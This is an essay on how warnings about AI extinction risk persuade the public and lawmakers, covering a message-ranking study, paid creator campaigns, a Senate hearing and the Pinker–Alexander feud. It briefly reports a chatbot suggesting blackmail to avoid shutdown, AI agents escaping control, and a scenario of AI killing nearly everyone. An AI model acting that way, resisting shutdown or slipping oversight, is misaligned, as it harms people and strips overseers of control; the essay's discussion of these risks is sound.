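In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which warnings about AI would make people act. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each message appeared roughly 3,500 times in all. Asking people to choose avoids a common problem with rating scales, which is that many respondents give everything a high score.

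Messages about jobs did best on average. Those about children came close behind and varied least from one to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling, and extinction came last. According to the abstract, extinction was last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

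The researchers offer three explanations. People defend themselves against reminders of death, and the researchers suspect that a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* triggers that defence. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic to them. And nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people have no personal experience to connect the warning to. The message test doesn't check any of these explanations, because it measured which messages people preferred and not why. Dislike of the subject, disbelief or dull wording could each have produced the same ranking.

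A forced choice also doesn't show how much people care. Even if every respondent were ready to sign a petition about all six themes, one theme would still come last. The same researchers report that around 60 per cent of people polled are concerned about losing control of AI. Their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely thought of political action as the answer and saw retraining as their own responsibility.

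Based on the test, the advice is to campaign on jobs and children to build demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. This strategy is hard for a rationalist to accept because it means leading with a reason other than the one that moves the speaker. It could also fail. Parents worried about chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit, which does nothing about superintelligence. And if the accountant joins a campaign about jobs and then learns that its organisers mainly fear extinction, she may trust them less than if they had told her at the start.

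The test took place before the summer of 2026, and its ranking may already be out of date. If people ignored extinction because they couldn't picture an AI escaping control, later news that hundreds of AI agents had done so should have made the theme stronger. But some people still dismiss the fear. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why campaigners against data centres have so little to do with those who fear extinction. The audience laughed, but they had come to hear a sceptic, so their reaction is weak evidence of how other people would respond.

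Wennerberg's better point is about tone. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has credentials as strong as anyone's in the field, yet to Wennerberg his estimate of more than 10 per cent read like a fun fact about the office. Another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, put the chance that AI would end normal life within a year at perhaps 20 per cent, but surrounded the figure with dry qualifications. People tend to judge how serious a danger is partly by how the person warning them behaves.

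### Trusted faces

Some campaigners now work through people whose audiences already trust them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the 2026 Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, which supported about a dozen experienced online creators for eight weeks. In return, 60 per cent of what they made in that time had to concern AI's effects on society, from automation at work to catastrophe. Most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. About 70 per cent of the TikTok followers of one fellow, Janet Oganah, are women, and many of her viewers are from the African diaspora. When she covers AI, she mostly discusses its effect on jobs.

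This is a change of strategy. Over the previous decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously. That spending placed many sympathisers in laboratories, universities and government but did not persuade most of the public.

The new approach reaches more people. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science series *SciShow* got 1.8 million.

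Nobody has published evidence of how many of those viewers changed their minds. Hank Green, who presents *SciShow* and whose endorsement would mean most to his viewers, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us is silly, though he takes the opposing views seriously. He has also done unpaid interviews with people on several sides of the debate, including one of the book's authors. A viewer who trusts Green has reason to conclude that the subject deserves attention, which is a weaker conclusion than that everyone will die.

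Popularity also rewards things other than good evidence. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one that flopped about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper, and the video then got 10 million views. The evidence was the same under either title, so if the new title convinced someone of the danger, it would be luck whether that belief was right.

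Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who spoke at the fellowship's closing event, found that strangers in bars and taxis didn't understand the movement's terms. But they listened when he told them plainly that he was an AI researcher and thought everyone might die. That sentence used both strategies, since he named his occupation before giving the warning.

Plain warnings also attract blame. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, insiders including a senior OpenAI executive blamed the language of "doomers", and an online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book asks for a treaty, so the attack isn't a fair reading of its advice, but a campaign that seeks a mass audience can't choose who hears it.

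### What lawmakers responded to

The direct strategy's clearest success in government is that the book persuaded Congressman Greg Casar before the summer's events. Zvi says Casar was then better prepared to react when they came. But Casar is one of 535 members of Congress, and nobody has counted how many of the others read the book and were not persuaded.

Soares used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, but that changed quickly after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. When he went to Washington in September 2026 to meet one representative, about six members of Congress came through the room. In an interview quoted by Zvi, he recalled basic questions, such as how much time was left and what they should do, and he had the impression that the members were asking these questions for the first time.

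Soares's degree and book had not changed since the spring. On Shapira's podcast, the journalist Robert Wright conceded that people like Shapira had had some effect on politicians but gave most of the credit to "the OpenAI agent swarm". That seems to explain the timing. The earlier work may still have mattered afterward, because members who wanted an explanation could call someone who had spent years preparing one.

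Senators have also called witnesses with other credentials. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. The witnesses Zvi named included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI systems, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. None came from MIRI. A pseudonymous observer who watched the hearing thought most of the senators understood how an AI that helps to build its successors might slip out of control, and one senator asked whether Congress should make that illegal. The senators didn't necessarily discuss extinction. The observer was a sympathiser who had expected worse, so the account is favourable, but it suggests that the senators accepted the part of the case that recent events had illustrated.

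### A debate for 10,000 dollars

In spring 2026 Yudkowsky debated an anonymous AI director, known as 47F, for a fee of 10,000 dollars. Shapira hosted the debate, and his producer said it went seriously viral. When the two reviewed it in early May, it had about 15,000 views on YouTube. *SciShow*'s sponsored episode had 120 times as many, although clips of the debate on other sites may have reached more people.

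Yudkowsky wore a steampunk costume to the debate, and the hosts spent a segment of their review explaining why. Another segment is titled with a viewer's comment, "Five Minutes In, Already Unhinged", though it's unclear which debater the viewer meant. Yudkowsky asked for the word "doom" to be left off the event because he thinks it harms the cause. He said afterwards that he would be willing to debate someone else.

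The event may have been a good exchange of arguments, but it looks poorly designed for winning the trust of strangers. The opponent had no public name, so nobody could weigh their standing or later hold them to what they said. The audience came largely through a channel that already shares Yudkowsky's fear. Newcomers who didn't know what to make of the argument had a costume and a fee to judge by. Rationalists can fairly say that a man's clothes have no bearing on whether AI will kill everyone, but people who can't follow the argument will judge by whatever else they can see.

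### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander began as admirers of each other's work. Pinker (2021), in *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, ranked a typical Alexander essay above 99 per cent of the opinion pieces in the mainstream press. This endorsement from a Harvard professor was valuable to a blogger who writes outside any university.

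Pinker had been sceptical of AI extinction scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and he became harsher in a 2023 email exchange that the writer Hanania published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* reprints the sharpest passage, in which Pinker complains that people who fear extinction lay out "a chain of abstract reasoning". He says they add one doubtful assumption after another, multiplying their ignorance each time, until they are far from anything experience could support. He calls this an occupational hazard of a community that distinguishes itself by "raw brainpower". The economist Tyler Cowen comments in the post that his own view is not far from Pinker's.

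The passage contains two complaints. The one about chains is an argument, similar to one Karnofsky had made in 2012. The one about the community is a judgment of its members, and a critic could make it just as easily if they were right.

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate with an audience vote. The stakes were $5,000 against $1,000, so whoever put up the larger sum would need a better than five-in-six chance of winning to expect a profit. Alexander accused Pinker of making or repeating claims that people fear AI because they are male, that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy, and that they should be laughed out of the room.

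Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined six days later. He wrote that such debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complicated question to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who turns up. He shared Alexander's respect for bets but thought people should bet on checkable predictions rather than on which speaker an audience prefers. He apologised for any offence, called Alexander's integrity inspiring, and said he had attacked only ideas, not Alexander himself.

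The professor had turned down the contest in which his fame and stage experience would have helped him most, citing rationalist principles. The evidence on persuasion supports his decision. An audience vote would have shown who argued more persuasively, and in the experiments on conspiracy theories, people were about as easy to argue into a false belief as out of one.

In his reply, Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, and wrote that he had proposed one because duelling is illegal in California. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on a stage. But he responded to Pinker's arguments before questioning his honour.

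Alexander disputes Pinker's claim that intelligence is not a single quantity, arguing that mental abilities tend to rise and fall together. This holds among people and, according to studies he cites, among rats and other animals. In AI systems, he reports, one factor accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in scores on a wide range of tests. He also recalls a joke paper that Ben Garfinkel, the critic of Yudkowsky's record, helped to write. It argues that machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions, and a snake is longer than a person but thinner. The argument fails because some machines, such as cruise ships, are clearly larger than people.

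The evidence counters the claim that "smarter" has no clear meaning for machines. It doesn't show what a much smarter machine would want or how much it could do without experiments, and those parts of Pinker's case matter more to the risk of extinction.

Alexander also appealed to the record of past predictions. In 2022 the AI critic Gary Marcus had noted that AI systems couldn't add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would manage it, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, and the next model did. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots failed to infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that progress would be exponential. Alexander has clearly been the better forecaster of how quickly AI would improve. Pinker has partly conceded this. A Chinese summary of his letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* (the title begins "Harvard psychologist"),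 reports that he admitted underestimating what language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them.

Alexander once gave different advice about Pinker. In a passage preserved on a page of quotations headed *Steven Pinker*, he told readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI that respect was never the point. He called Pinker "a black box" that produces arguments for readers to evaluate, and said that obviously false arguments do no harm because readers can reject them quickly. This is the rationalist norm in its purest form, and by that standard there was no reason to duel in 2026.

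The advice suits readers who can sort Pinker's good arguments from his bad ones. But the dispute had since reached an audience of millions, and for the many who can't do this, Pinker's name is a large part of the evidence. When Shermer interviewed Pinker in November, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), the programme notes listed his Harvard chair, his membership of the National Academy of Sciences and his two selections as a Pulitzer finalist. None of these honours is for work on AI. Alexander's anger makes sense if he thinks the public gives such a list too much weight, but it also implies that a speaker's standing matters a great deal to what most people believe.

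Pinker and Alexander were closer on policy than their insults suggest. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and badly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful engineering with independent oversight and legal liability. Alexander puts the chance of extinction at about 20 per cent, wants more safety research, and favours an international agreement to slow AI down. Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, imagines the novelist telling both men that they agree AI is dangerous and needs regulating, then awarding each of them points for their letters. The piece appeared within two months of Pinker refusing a debate because he did not want the matter to become a spectator sport.

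Pinker gets one of those points for calling Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points" in a 52-minute answer published on 23 November. The answer opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. *AI 2027* originally gave 2027 as the single most likely year for its forecast, though its authors' median dates were later. Pinker pointed out that 2027 was then about six weeks away. An uneventful year wouldn't refute the forecast, given those later medians, but readers with no technical training can check the prediction.
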